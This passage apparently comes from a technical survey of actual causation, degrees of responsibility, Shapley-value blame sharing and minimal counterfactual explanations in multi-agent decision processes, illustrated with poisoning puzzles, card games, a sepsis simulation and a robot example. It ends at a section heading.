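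Saving the victim requires intervening on both of the assassin's actions, because if only the first poisoning were prevented, the assassin would find clean water at the second chance and poison it then. By the but-for test, the cause of death is therefore the first poisoning together with the assassin's doing nothing at the second chance, even though doing nothing harmed nobody. Halpern's definition handles this case well because it allows the second action to be held at its actual value, which makes the first poisoning a cause by itself.

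In the second case, by contrast, a bodyguard can put an antidote into either the victim's water or wine. The antidote works only against poison in the same drink. An assassin sees which drink has the antidote and then poisons the other one.

| Situation | Antidote | Poison | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | water | wine | dies |
| Assassin chooses water | water | water | lives |
| Bodyguard chooses wine | wine | water | dies |
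| Bodyguard chooses wine, assassin's choice held fixed | wine | wine | lives |

The assassin's choice of the wine is a but-for cause of the death. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice of the water is also a cause, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. The two older definitions give the same result. Yet the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, since the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink was unprotected.

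### The revised definition

Triantafyllou and colleagues draw one requirement from each case.

- **Counterfactual eligibility.** An action can be part of a cause only if the agent has the same information state at that moment in the actual run and in the counterfactual run that removes the outcome.
- **Joint minimality.** The actions in the cause and the contingency, taken together, must include nothing superfluous. Halpern's third clause asks this only of the cause.

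In the first case, eligibility excludes the assassin's inaction at the second chance, because the assassin would have found clean water there instead of poisoned water. In the second case, joint minimality excludes the bodyguard, because showing that the antidote mattered requires intervening on both the bodyguard's action and the assassin's, when intervening on the assassin's alone is enough.

Their definition includes both requirements. Let A and W be sets of actions with actual values a and w. Then A = a is an actual cause of φ in context u, under the contingency W = w′, if three clauses hold.

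1. A = a and W = w together form a but-for cause of φ, and for some a′, (M, u) ⊨ [A ← a′, W ← w′] ¬φ.
2. For every action in A, the agent's information state in this changed run is the same as in the actual run.
3. For every action in W, the agent's information state in the changed run is different.

In practice, one finds a minimal set of actions whose change would have removed the outcome. The actions in this set that agents took on unchanged information form the cause, and the rest form the contingency. By this method, the first poisoning is the only cause in the first case, and the assassin's choice of the wine is the only cause in the second.

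The contingency may give an action a value it did not actually have, which Halpern's 2015 definition forbids. Such values are hard to avoid when agents react to one another, because an agent in a changed situation may be unable to repeat its actual action, as when a card player no longer holds the card they actually played.

Restricting contingencies to actions makes the verdict in the rock-throwing case depend on what Billy saw, which should have no bearing on whose rock broke the bottle. Billy's miss is not an action, so a contingency cannot hold it fixed. If the children throw without watching each other, neither child's information changes, and the definition counts the two throws as a single joint cause. If Billy saw Suzy throw before throwing his own rock, his throw becomes part of the contingency and Suzy's is the only cause.

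### What Halpern could reply

Halpern justifies the modified definition by the principle that what matters is what actually happened. The assassin did poison the wine, so an investigator may hold that fact fixed. Given that fact, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim.

Triantafyllou and colleagues answer that the actual situation includes the conditions under which an agent decided. The assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water. However, they can't apply this principle to contingencies. In the first poisoning, the assassin left the water alone only because it already contained poison, so a strict version would stop Halpern's definition from finding any cause of that death. They therefore apply the principle only to causes. This doesn't exclude the bodyguard, who acted first and on unchanged information. The bodyguard is excluded by joint minimality,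 a condition that doesn't depend on anyone's reasons for acting.

The revised definition also fails to resolve the case that opens their paper, Hitchcock's story of an assassin who poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added an antidote. The victim dies only if one removes the antidote and keeps the poison, so these two actions form a minimal set. In that scenario, the assassin would have acted on different information than in the actual case, so the poisoning belongs to the contingency and the antidote remains a cause of survival, as under Halpern's definition.

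Halpern handles Hitchcock's story with a normality ranking, which admits only witnesses at least as normal as the actual world. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that this ranking rules out too much when there are two drinks. The victim lives only in worlds where the poison and antidote are in the same drink, and an assassin who can see the antidote would never poison that drink. If all such worlds rank below the actual one, the death has no cause under any of Halpern's three definitions. They say the ranking could also be added to the revised definition, but that would have the same effect.

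This objection depends on giving the assassin only two options. If the assassin could also have walked away, there is a world with no poison in it, and a normality ranking that covers what people ought to do would put that world at least as high as the actual one. Halpern's definition with normality would then count the poisoning, but not the antidote's place, as a cause. The two-drink case is a good argument against the plain definition but less convincing against the version with normality.

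### Causes of a lost card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of Goofspiel to test how often the definitions disagree. In this card game, players bid for prizes. Four players each hold cards numbered 1 to N, and a shuffled deck with the same numbers supplies the prizes. In every round each player plays one card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize's value in points. One team consists of two agents that follow simple rules. The first tries to match the prize, while the second plays its highest card for large prizes and its lowest for small ones. The other team plays partly at random and belongs to the environment, and a Gumbel-max model represents chance.

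For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents had lost or drawn and searched exhaustively for the causes of their failure to win. They considered at most four actions at a time, including both the cause and the contingency.

In one game with five cards, the prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, every player played the card equal to each prize, and the game ended 0–0. The revised definition gives nine causes even here. One is the first agent's opening 5, because the team would have won by a point if that agent had opened with a 1 or a 2. Halpern's definition violates the eligibility requirement in the same game. It counts the card the first agent played in the third round as part of a cause, although playing the 1 instead of the 4 in the second round would have changed that agent's third-round hand from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 4.

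With six cards the two agents take twelve actions per game. In at least half of these games, the older definitions broke the requirements at least this often:

| Definition | Actions in causes despite changed information | Cause and contingency pairs with superfluous actions |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | 3 of 12 | none |
| Halpern's modified | 2 of 12 | 4 |

Most of these games had at least 13 pairs under Halpern's definition. A stricter version, which also forbids superfluous variables in the contingency, removes many but not all of the violations in the last column.

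Triantafyllou and colleagues then computed each agent's degree of responsibility before and after correcting the violations. The largest combined change for the two agents in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. A change of 200% would mean that both agents went from no responsibility to full responsibility or the reverse. These maximums don't show how much a definition usually matters. For one standard measure, removing the superfluous pairs changed the result in only one game out of 250.

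The experiment measures how often the definitions disagree, not which is right, because the revised definition meets both requirements by construction and nobody judged the games independently. The counts also depend on what the modeller includes in the information state. The players in these games do not track which cards the others have discarded. If an agent instead remembered all its own moves, changing one move would change its information for the rest of the game, so no cause could contain two of that agent's actions. This would remove actions from the causes even if the agent never used what it remembered.

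### Degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines the standard measure of responsibility. An event that is not a cause has degree of responsibility 0. A cause has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch sides before a given voter's vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter has degree 1. Suzy has degree 1/2 for the broken bottle, because the outcome depends on her throw only if Billy's is removed. Billy has degree 0, because his throw is not a cause.

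Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. In the close election, each of the six voters on the winning side has degree 1, and Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the measure does not behave like a probability. Nor is it a moral judgment, since Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what people intended and what else they could have done. Their degree of blame, discussed earlier, adds only what the agent believed.

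Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt the measure to score agents instead of events. For each cause with its contingency, they divide the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and contingency. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest such fraction. In the case with two drinks, the assassin's degree is 1 under either definition, while the bodyguard's is 1/2 under Halpern's definition and 0 under the revised one.

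Under this measure, planning a second attempt in case the first fails halves the assassin's responsibility for the same death, which is a flaw. The cause contains one action, the first poisoning, and the contingency contains another, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. An assassin who planned to poison the water once and then leave would have degree 1.

The proposed repair leaves an agent's own contingency actions out of the denominator, so the assassin's degree of responsibility becomes 1/(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 under either plan. It also replaces the highest fraction with a weighted average over all causes and contingencies, so that an agent with many ways to change the outcome can score higher than an agent with one. The analyst chooses the weights. In the drawn game, most of the responsibility moves from the first agent to the second as the weights account for more detail, partly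 because the second agent had three alternative opening cards that could have led to a win and the first had two.

The repair leaves a loophole because it discounts only the agent's own backup plans. Suppose an accomplice waits by the table and will poison the water if the assassin fails to. The accomplice's action is the contingency and counts in the denominator, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is again 1/2, and the accomplice, who did nothing, has a degree of 0.

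### Searching for causes under a budget

The exhaustive search behind the Goofspiel results is too slow for longer games. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces it with Monte Carlo tree search, which is used in game-playing programs and spends most of its time on the branches that have scored best so far.

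1. Choose a time step, an agent and an alternative action, leaving out whatever the agent would do anyway given the changes made so far. Then either stop or add another change.
2. Replay the run with the same noise and all the chosen changes. If the outcome disappears, sort the changed actions into cause and contingency and compute each agent's degree of responsibility.
3. Pass these scores back up the branch to guide later rounds, along with a measure of how close the changes came to altering the outcome, such as the final margin in a card game.
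4. Cut off branches that could only add actions to a set that already works, since the result could not be minimal. If a set that scored earlier turns out not to be minimal, erase its score.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on team Goofspiel and on two trick-taking games, Euchre and Spades. With ten cards per player and known noise, it always reached the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. An exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and more than 6 billion in Spades. In the full 13-card version of Goofspiel, the method reached the best known values in 96% of attempts.

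The comparison with 10 billion steps overstates the method's advantage, because a complete search also proves that no better answer exists, whereas the tree search can find the right answer without being able to confirm it. A fairer comparison is with a brute-force search through the same tree, which the researchers also stopped as soon as it found the right answer. Compared with that search, the method reduced the work by at least 30% in several settings and by almost a factor of five in one.

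When the noise is unknown, the method draws ten contexts that fit the record and averages the results. The error was at most 0.25 in more than three-quarters of attempts. With no more than four actions in play, 0.25 is the difference between a degree of 1/2 and one of 3/4. Longer searches did not help, because in many games the record did not contain enough information about the noise. These figures also assume the Gumbel-max mechanism, so a real case would add uncertainty about the mechanism itself.

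### Dividing responsibility by the Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to anything in particular, which is awkward when several parties must share a cost. Other researchers therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games. Let v(S) be the amount of the outcome that a group S of agents accounts for. With n agents, agent j's share is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

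where S runs over all groups that do not contain j. This is the amount j adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the agents could join.

The average matters most when two errors cause a failure only in combination. Correcting either error prevents the failure, so testing one error at a time gives each a responsibility of 1, for a total of 2. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for tracing failures of language-model agents, therefore uses the Shapley value, which gives each error 1/2.

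In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) apply the rule to two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction at right angles. Neither car brakes, and they crash. The first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 if it had braked, and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib define v(S) as the lowest crash probability that the other cars could have achieved while the cars in S kept to their policies.

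| Cars that keep to their policies | Lowest crash probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The first car's share is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. The shares sum to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is a risk that the cars could not have avoided whatever they did.

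This approach holds policies fixed instead of actions, so it needs no clause about information to clear the bodyguard of responsibility. An assassin who follows the policy poisons whichever drink has no antidote, so the bodyguard's choice never makes a difference. The assassin's share of responsibility is 1 and the bodyguard's is 0.

The calculation also ignores what happened in the run. In the example where an accomplice would have poisoned the water if the assassin had not, either policy alone guarantees the death, so each agent gets 1/2, although only the assassin poisoned it. Mu and Najib's shares suit questions about how a group had arranged to behave, but they can't identify who killed the victim.

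### How an action's effect reaches the outcome

Changing an agent's action can affect an outcome directly through the state or indirectly through other agents' reactions. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues separate these two effects in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024). In their main example, an AI recommends a treatment for a simulated sepsis patient in each round, and a clinician can override it. In one run the treatment failed. According to their causal model, it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation.

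The method compares three versions of the run, all with noise that fits the record:

- the actual run, in which the treatment failed;
- the changed run, in which the patient gets vasopressors at step 10 and everything afterwards follows from that;
- a mixed run, in which the patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but both agents then act as they would have acted in the changed run.

The difference between the actual run and the mixed run is the effect that passes through the agents, here 0.374. The difference between the mixed run and the changed run is the effect that passes through the patient's state, here 0.446. The two effects add up to the total because the mixed run cancels out. One could also start with the state, by changing the treatment at step 10 and keeping all later actions as they were. That generally divides the same total differently, and the paper does not average over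 the two orders.

The Shapley value then divides the agents' part of the effect among them. It uses v(S), the effect when only the agents in S act as in the changed run and the others repeat their actual actions. This quantity comes from *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023). The whole effect divides as follows.

| Route | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| The patient's state | 54.4% |
| The AI's later reactions | 26.5% |
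| The clinician's own later reactions | 19.1% |

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues suggest using such figures to refine blame. A clinician should foresee what a treatment does to a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it, and on that view deserves 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. The suggestion is reasonable, but the calculation starts from the clinician's failure to override and leaves out the AI's part in recommending ventilation.

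Dividing the state's part of the effect among successive states requires a different rule, based on variance. A state's share is proportional to how much learning the noise at that step, given all earlier noise, reduces uncertainty about this part of the effect. In the example, almost everything goes to the patient's state at step 13. Time already orders the states, so the rule doesn't need to average over possible orders. The rule finds the steps where chance influenced the outcome, which may not be where the effect was largest. It can't divide the effect if nothing after the changed action is uncertain.

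In a broader test, the researchers simulated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The separate effects through the clinician and through the AI did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares add up by construction. The clinician's share fell as their trust in the AI increased, and it reached zero once they never overrode a recommendation.

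All of this relies on an assumption called noise monotonicity, which puts the possible states in a fixed order and requires that a higher noise value never leads to an earlier state in that order. The interval recipe satisfies this assumption, and its answers depend on the chosen order. Repeating the sepsis experiment with five other random orders gave similar averages. This suggests that the averages don't depend much on the order, but it doesn't show that the figure of 0.82 for a single patient would hold under a different order.

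In a second experiment, a language model acts as planner in a simulated grid, telling two robots which objects to collect and where to take them. Both robots collect pink objects, worth 180 each. The researchers then force the second robot to pick up a green one, worth 150. The planner responds by sending that robot to the green delivery point along a route with a smaller penalty, and in one sampled pair of runs the total reward rises from 183.2 to 199. The second robot gets the agents' entire share of the effect, and the first gets a share of zero because it would have done the same in any case.

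The planner's share is also zero, even though its new instruction sent the robot along the new route. The method gives the second robot the moves it would have made in the changed run, and those moves already reflect the new instruction. It then makes no difference whether the planner repeats its old instruction or issues the new one. An agent that only gives instructions therefore always has a share of zero, however much the others depend on it.

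## Explaining an outcome by the fewest changed actions

Someone reviewing a failed run often cares more about which few decisions to reconsider than about how responsibility divides among everyone involved. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for explanations of the form "had these k actions been different, this run would have gone better". Given one recorded run, their method finds the set of at most k action changes that would have improved the outcome most.

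### Counting the changes

The method needs a causal mechanism as well as the recorded run. It has three steps.

1. Build a counterfactual decision process for the run. For every step t, state s and action a, compute P̃ₜ(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state would have been s′ if the agent had been in s and taken a, given the transition actually recorded at step t. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the Gumbel-max model here, but the other two steps work with any mechanism.
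2. Add a counter c for the changes still available. Any action other than the recorded one, aₜ, uses up a change. Once c is 0, the agent has to repeat the recorded actions.
3. Work backward from the end of the run to find the best policy.

Let V(s, t, c) be the highest expected reward from step t onward, and let R(s, a) be the immediate reward. Then

V(s, t, c) = max { Q(aₜ, c), max over a ≠ aₜ of Q(a, c − 1) }, where

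Q(a, c) = R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̃ₜ(s′ | s, a) V(s′, t + 1, c).

With c = 0, only the recorded action is available. The work is proportional to the length of the run, the number of actions, k, and the square of the number of states.

The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of changes. The record rarely determines the noise completely, so the best use of a remaining change can depend on the state the imagined run has reached. The counter guarantees that the policy never makes more than k changes.

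### A three-step example

The method must be able to repeat a recorded action in a different state, so the walking robot from the earlier example now has the same two actions in every state. A cautious step means walking slowly when steady and bracing when slipping. A hasty step means walking fast when steady and striding on when slipping. In the threshold model, a steady robot slips if U is below 0.1 on a cautious step or 0.3 on a hasty one. A slipping robot falls if U is below 0.2 on a cautious step or 0.6 on a hasty one.

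The robot takes three hasty steps. It stays steady on the first, slips on the second and falls on the third, so U₁ was at least 0.3, U₂ was below 0.3 and U₃ was below 0.6. The only reward is 1 if the robot has not fallen by the end, so V is the probability that it would have stayed up.

At the third step, a slipping robot that takes a hasty step is certain to fall, since that is what happened. With a cautious step it falls only if U₃ was below 0.2, which has probability 1/3, so it stays up with probability 2/3. A steady robot can't fall in one step.

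At the second step, a hasty move leads to a slip for certain, and a cautious one leads to a slip with probability 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. If the robot has one change left, it stays up with probability 2/3 whether it uses the change here or saves it for the third step. With two changes, it can take a cautious second step and, if it slips anyway, a cautious third one, which raises the probability to 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 8/9.

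The robot stayed steady on its hasty first step, so it would have stayed steady on a cautious one too, and changing this action would make no difference.

| Changes allowed | Best policy | Probability of staying up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeat the record | 0 |
| 1 | Cautious second step, or cautious third step | 2/3 |
| 2 | Cautious second step, then a cautious third step if it slips | 8/9 |

Hasty steps triple the risk of a slip, but the first one did no harm in this run. The published algorithm replaces a recorded action only if another is strictly better, so with the tie in the middle row it would keep the second step and change the third. A user would then not learn that changing the second step would have helped just as much.

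The choice of mechanism can break the tie. With an independent draw for every combination of state and action, making only the second step cautious keeps the robot up with probability 0.9, and making only the third step cautious does so with probability 0.8.

### Therapy sessions

Tsirtsis and colleagues tried the method on records from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. The 73 patients each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was the severity of a patient's depression, on a five-level scale based on a questionnaire that patients filled in at each session. The action was the theme of the session, of which there were eleven.

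Changing up to three session themes improved the expected outcome only modestly for most patients, and by more than 3% for a fifth of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues took this as a sign that most therapists had chosen themes almost optimally. But the gains would also be small if a session's theme had little effect on severity, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The suggested changes clustered around three sessions, the earliest when the patient began to get worse after a partial recovery. The policy replaced work on thought patterns with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to resume pleasant activities. A clinical psychology researcher from the trial found this sensible, because work on thought patterns is hard when symptoms are severe. This reason applies to therapy in general, so it supports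 the estimated transition probabilities more than the claim about this patient. The estimates also rest on little data, since the records contain an average of at most about 25 transitions for each of the 55 combinations of severity and theme.

### Minimal robust counterfactual interventions

In October 2026, Lally and colleagues replaced the Gumbel-max model in this method with the counterfactual ranges described earlier, which allow for both causal and statistical uncertainty. Suppose a recorded run earned less than some threshold λ. A policy is a **minimal robust counterfactual intervention** if, for some number k\*,

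- it never changes more than k\* of the recorded actions, whatever course the imagined run takes;
- its expected reward is at least λ under every counterfactual process that the ranges allow;
- no policy limited to fewer than k\* changes achieves this.

The algorithm adds a pessimistic step to the same backward calculation. For each action, it picks the transition probabilities within the allowed ranges that give the lowest value. To find them by hand, one sets the probability of every next state to its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst next states first, up to their upper limits. The algorithm computes the resulting value for k = 0, 1, 2, ..., and k\* is the first k for which the value reaches λ. Reversing the inequalities explains a success by finding the fewest changes that would have brought the reward below λ.

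In the robot example, the threshold model is the least favourable one. No mechanism with the same transition probabilities makes a slip after a cautious second step, or a fall after a cautious third one, more likely than 1/3, so the probabilities in the table are guaranteed. One change is enough if λ is 0.6, and two are enough if λ is 0.8. If λ is 0.9, even three changes can't guarantee a probability that high.

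In larger models, the method may require more changes than necessary, because the ranges limit each probability separately and the worst case may combine values that no single causal model would produce. It will not require too few changes as long as the true probabilities lie within the estimated intervals and the true mechanism satisfies stability and monotonicity.

### Testing the interventions

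Lally and colleagues estimated interval models from 100,000 simulated runs. They computed policies for 100 recorded runs in each environment, allowing changes to all but one action, and evaluated each policy under the least favourable counterfactual process consistent with the true transition probabilities.

| Environment | Best possible | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 283 | 283 | 227 |
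| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.80 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

The robust policies again lead by design. Their closeness to the best possible values in three of the four cases is more informative, because it means that estimating the probabilities from data lowered their values only slightly there. The gap between the robust and Gumbel-max policies in Frozen Lake is also large enough to matter. An agent there earns 100 for fetching a frisbee and loses 100 for falling through the ice, and the Gumbel-max policy's average worst case is a small loss where a clear gain was available. The comparison doesn't show which policy would do better if the Gumbel-max model were correct, because that model can violate monotonicity and so fall outside the range of processes considered.

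The Gumbel-max method also often gave a smaller number of changes than was needed to guarantee reaching the threshold across all the mechanisms, especially in the less random GridWorld and in Aircraft. The smaller number might still be right for the true mechanism.

One GridWorld run shows how much the explanation depends on the threshold. The agent had to cross a four-by-four grid to the opposite corner and walked into a fire on the way. With one change allowed, the best policy alters the second action and sends the agent back towards the start. Most of the imagined runs then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal, because the agent must repeat its remaining original moves from different squares. With two changes, the policy keeps the second action and alters the move that led into the fire, so the shorter explanation is not part of the longer one. Over 60% of the imagined runs then reach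 the goal. Asking how the agent could have avoided the fire therefore points an engineer to different decisions than asking how it could have succeeded.

### How this differs from finding actual causes

Lally and colleagues call their interventions a robust, policy-based analogue of actual causes. Both are based on minimal changes that would have altered the outcome, but they can differ on which actions mattered.

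Whether an action was an actual cause depends on the context that occurred, but the algorithm chooses changes that do well on average over all the contexts that fit the record. Suppose the robot's noise was in fact U₂ = 0.2 and U₃ = 0.1. A cautious second step would have prevented the slip, so the hasty second step was an actual cause of the fall. A cautious third step would not have helped, yet the algorithm recommends it when allowed one change. If instead U₂ was 0.05 and U₃ was 0.4, the second step was not a cause, because the robot would have slipped at either speed. The two-change policy still alters that step, and then prevents the fall by reacting to the slip. A user can conclude that the policy was a good choice given the record, but not that every action it changes was a cause.

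A fewest-changes answer may also leave out causes. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) shows this with obstacles instead of actions. A neural network steers a simulated car along a track, and the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash without the others, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 1 or only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because the other has the same effect. Removing both does, so the pair is a but-for cause. Removing obstacle 6 alone also prevents the crash, so a search for the fewest changes would return only obstacle 6 and leave out obstacles 1 and 3, which caused the car to steer into it. The paper also counts the crash as avoided if the car hits a different obstacle instead, so its answer depends on how one describes the outcome, as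 it did in GridWorld.

Preemption causes a different problem. Suppose a robot arm knocks a glass off a table a moment before a slamming door would have done so. If nothing the arm could have done would have saved the glass, the method finds no intervention. Protecting the glass would require dealing with the door, but the arm's swing was still an actual cause under Halpern's definition, just as Suzy's throw was.

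The method assumes that the agent repeats every recorded action that the method doesn't change. In the earlier case of the assassin with two chances to poison the water, changing the first poisoning is enough to save the victim, because the assassin then repeats the recorded inaction at the second chance. This agrees with Halpern's verdict, but it is wrong as a prediction, since the assassin would have tried again. The method may also predict poorly what a driver would do after braking earlier, because the imagined driver repeats every recorded turn of the wheel, and any sensible adjustment to the new situation counts as a further change.

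### Changing the strategy instead of the run

Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the smallest change to a whole policy (a "strategy" in their terms). They start with a strategy that leads to a bad outcome too often and find the closest one that keeps that outcome's probability below a chosen limit. Their distance measure adds the number of states in which the strategy changes, the average size of the changes, and the largest change.

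In their example, an impatient client applies for a loan. The application contains an error with probability 0.05, after which the client eventually gives up. Otherwise the bank grants the loan straight away half the time and asks for revisions the other half. The client responds to such a request by quitting with probability 0.7 and resubmitting with probability 0.3, and the bank rejects a fifth of resubmissions. Counting quitting as a rejection, the probability of rejection is

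0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411.

To bring this below 0.2, the client only has to change one decision, resubmitting with probability 0.86. The probability of rejection is then 0.198.

The value 0.198 is an interventional probability, so calculating it requires no causal mechanism. The client can use it to predict how future applications would go, and the bank can use it to find where clients give up too early. It generally doesn't show what would have happened to a particular past application, though it comes close for clients who quit. Quitting always leads to rejection, so the record of a client who quit contains no information about how a resubmission would have gone. Under every mechanism, the resubmission would have succeeded with probability 0.8.

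The optimisation is hard because the probability of the bad outcome depends on products of unknowns. For models built from a bank's records and a skills-testing service, the optimisation took at most about five seconds. For the largest models, built from music-streaming sessions, Kobialka and colleagues could solve only the cases in which the limit was trivially easy or impossible to meet. The rest timed out.

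Sometimes no change of actions would have helped. Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, describe a driver who starts at a coffee shop while the truck is at a depot that nobody can reach on foot. They search for the smallest change to the planning problem itself, which here is to start the driver at the depot. This shows the user that the failure came from the setup rather than the plan.

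### Continuous states and actions

*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) keeps a finite set of actions but allows continuous states, such as vital signs and speeds. It assumes that each recorded transition reveals its noise exactly. Suppose a model treats a patient's blood pressure as a prediction plus noise. It predicts 80 after the recorded treatment and 90 after an alternative, and the actual reading was 86. The noise was therefore +6, and the alternative would have led to a reading of 96. Because the noise is known, each choice of changed actions leads to exactly one imagined run, so the explanation is a list of actions.

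This certainty comes from the assumed mechanism. If the noise is symmetric around zero, a model that adds it under the recorded treatment and subtracts it under the alternative has the same transition probabilities but implies a reading of 84.

Continuous states also make the search harder, because different histories rarely lead to the same state and share one entry in the table of values, as many do when the number of states is finite. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard with continuous states. Their search algorithm still finds the best list of changes if similar states evolve in similar ways, though it may be slow in the worst case.

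When the actions are continuous too, counting changes is less useful, because a tiny adjustment to an insulin dose would count as much as doubling it. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up the relative sizes of the changes,

D = Σₜ |aₜ − aₜ′| / (|aₜ| + δ),

where aₜ is the recorded action, aₜ′ is the alternative, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They look for a run from the same starting state that earns more reward at the smallest distance D. In practice they train a new policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for distance at the end of each run.

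Dong and colleagues use no causal model, and every new run has fresh noise. By their definition, repeating the same actions with better luck would be a perfect explanation, at distance zero. This is a problem in practice. In Lunar Lander, their method found a better run for 81% of the recorded runs in one setting and 82% in another, while rerunning the old policy, their baseline, did so for 61% and 50%. Because rerunning the old policy so often gives a better result, a single improved run is weak evidence that the changed actions caused the improvement. A user can conclude that the new policy tends to do better from such starting states, but would need the noise of the recorded run to conclude anything about that run.

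## Explaining why the agent chose its action

When a delivery robot takes the bridge and fails, its owner may ask why it failed or why it took the bridge. The two answers may have nothing in common. A gust of wind may have caused the failure, but it can't explain the choice, because the robot chose its route before the gust. A low battery may explain why the robot took the bridge, which was the shorter route, without having contributed to the failure. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining choices, and points out that the method can't explain why an action with uncertain results had the result it did.

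### Causes that explain nothing to the listener

An explanation also depends on who receives it. Someone who knows that a man with lung cancer worked with asbestos may need to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer may need to hear about his job. Halpern and Pearl therefore define an explanation as a fact that the listener does not know, and that would be a cause of the outcome in every context the listener considers possible where the fact holds. Let K be the set of contexts the listener considers possible. Then X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if four conditions hold.

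- **EX1.** φ holds in every context in K. The listener already knows that the outcome happened.
- **EX2.** In every context in K where X = x holds, it satisfies the first two clauses of the definition of an actual cause, AC1 and AC2.
- **EX3.** No smaller set of events satisfies EX2.
- **EX4.** X = x holds in some contexts in K and fails in others, so it would be news to the listener.

They use the 2005 definition of a cause here, but say that another definition could take its place.

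A cause of an event does not always explain it. Suppose that two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and one match alone would not burn it. Each match is then a but-for cause of the fire. The listener has seen the fire but doesn't know about the arsonists, and so considers it possible that only one of them dropped a match and lightning burned the forest. The match would not be a cause in that case, so one match fails EX2, and only the two together explain the fire. Halpern and Pearl remark that naming one arsonist would only start a search for the accomplice. If the listener already knows that nothing except these two matches could have started the fire, they can infer that both fell, so the explanation fails EX4.

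Requests to explain an agent's behaviour work in the same way. Nashed and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has stopped behind a truck. The passenger can see the truck, which may well be a cause of the stop, but doesn't know whether the car is waiting for it to move, is waiting for a chance to pass, or has a technical fault.

### Partial explanations

EX2 is strict because a single exception is enough to break it. Suppose Victoria has a tan, and someone explains that she went to the Canary Islands. If the listener thinks it may have been cloudy there and that she may have got the tan at a salon, the holiday is not a full explanation. Halpern and Pearl call it a partial explanation and measure its goodness by

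P(X = x is a cause of φ | X = x),

where the probabilities are the listener's after learning that φ happened. If the listener is 90% sure that it was sunny, given the tan and the trip, the goodness is 0.9.

For a single event, this is the same as Pearl's probability of actual causation with the event and the outcome as evidence, so it has the same problem of the unknown mechanism. If a customer knows that a delivery failed but not which route the robot took, the goodness of the explanation "it took the bridge" can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

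An explanation can have high goodness and still be uninformative. If the listener thinks there is a tiny chance that the forest burned without oxygen, the presence of oxygen is a very good partial explanation of the fire, but it adds little to what the listener already believes. Halpern and Pearl therefore also define explanatory power as the probability, judged before the listener learned of the outcome, that X = x would cause it, given that X = x holds. Oxygen has very little explanatory power because forests full of oxygen rarely burn. A falling barometer has no explanatory power for rain because it never causes rain. For the bridge, explanatory power equals the probability of necessity and sufficiency, so it too depends on the mechanism. More detailed explanations tend to have more power but are less likely to be true, and Halpern and Pearl offer no rule for balancing power against probability.

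### Writing the choice itself as a causal model

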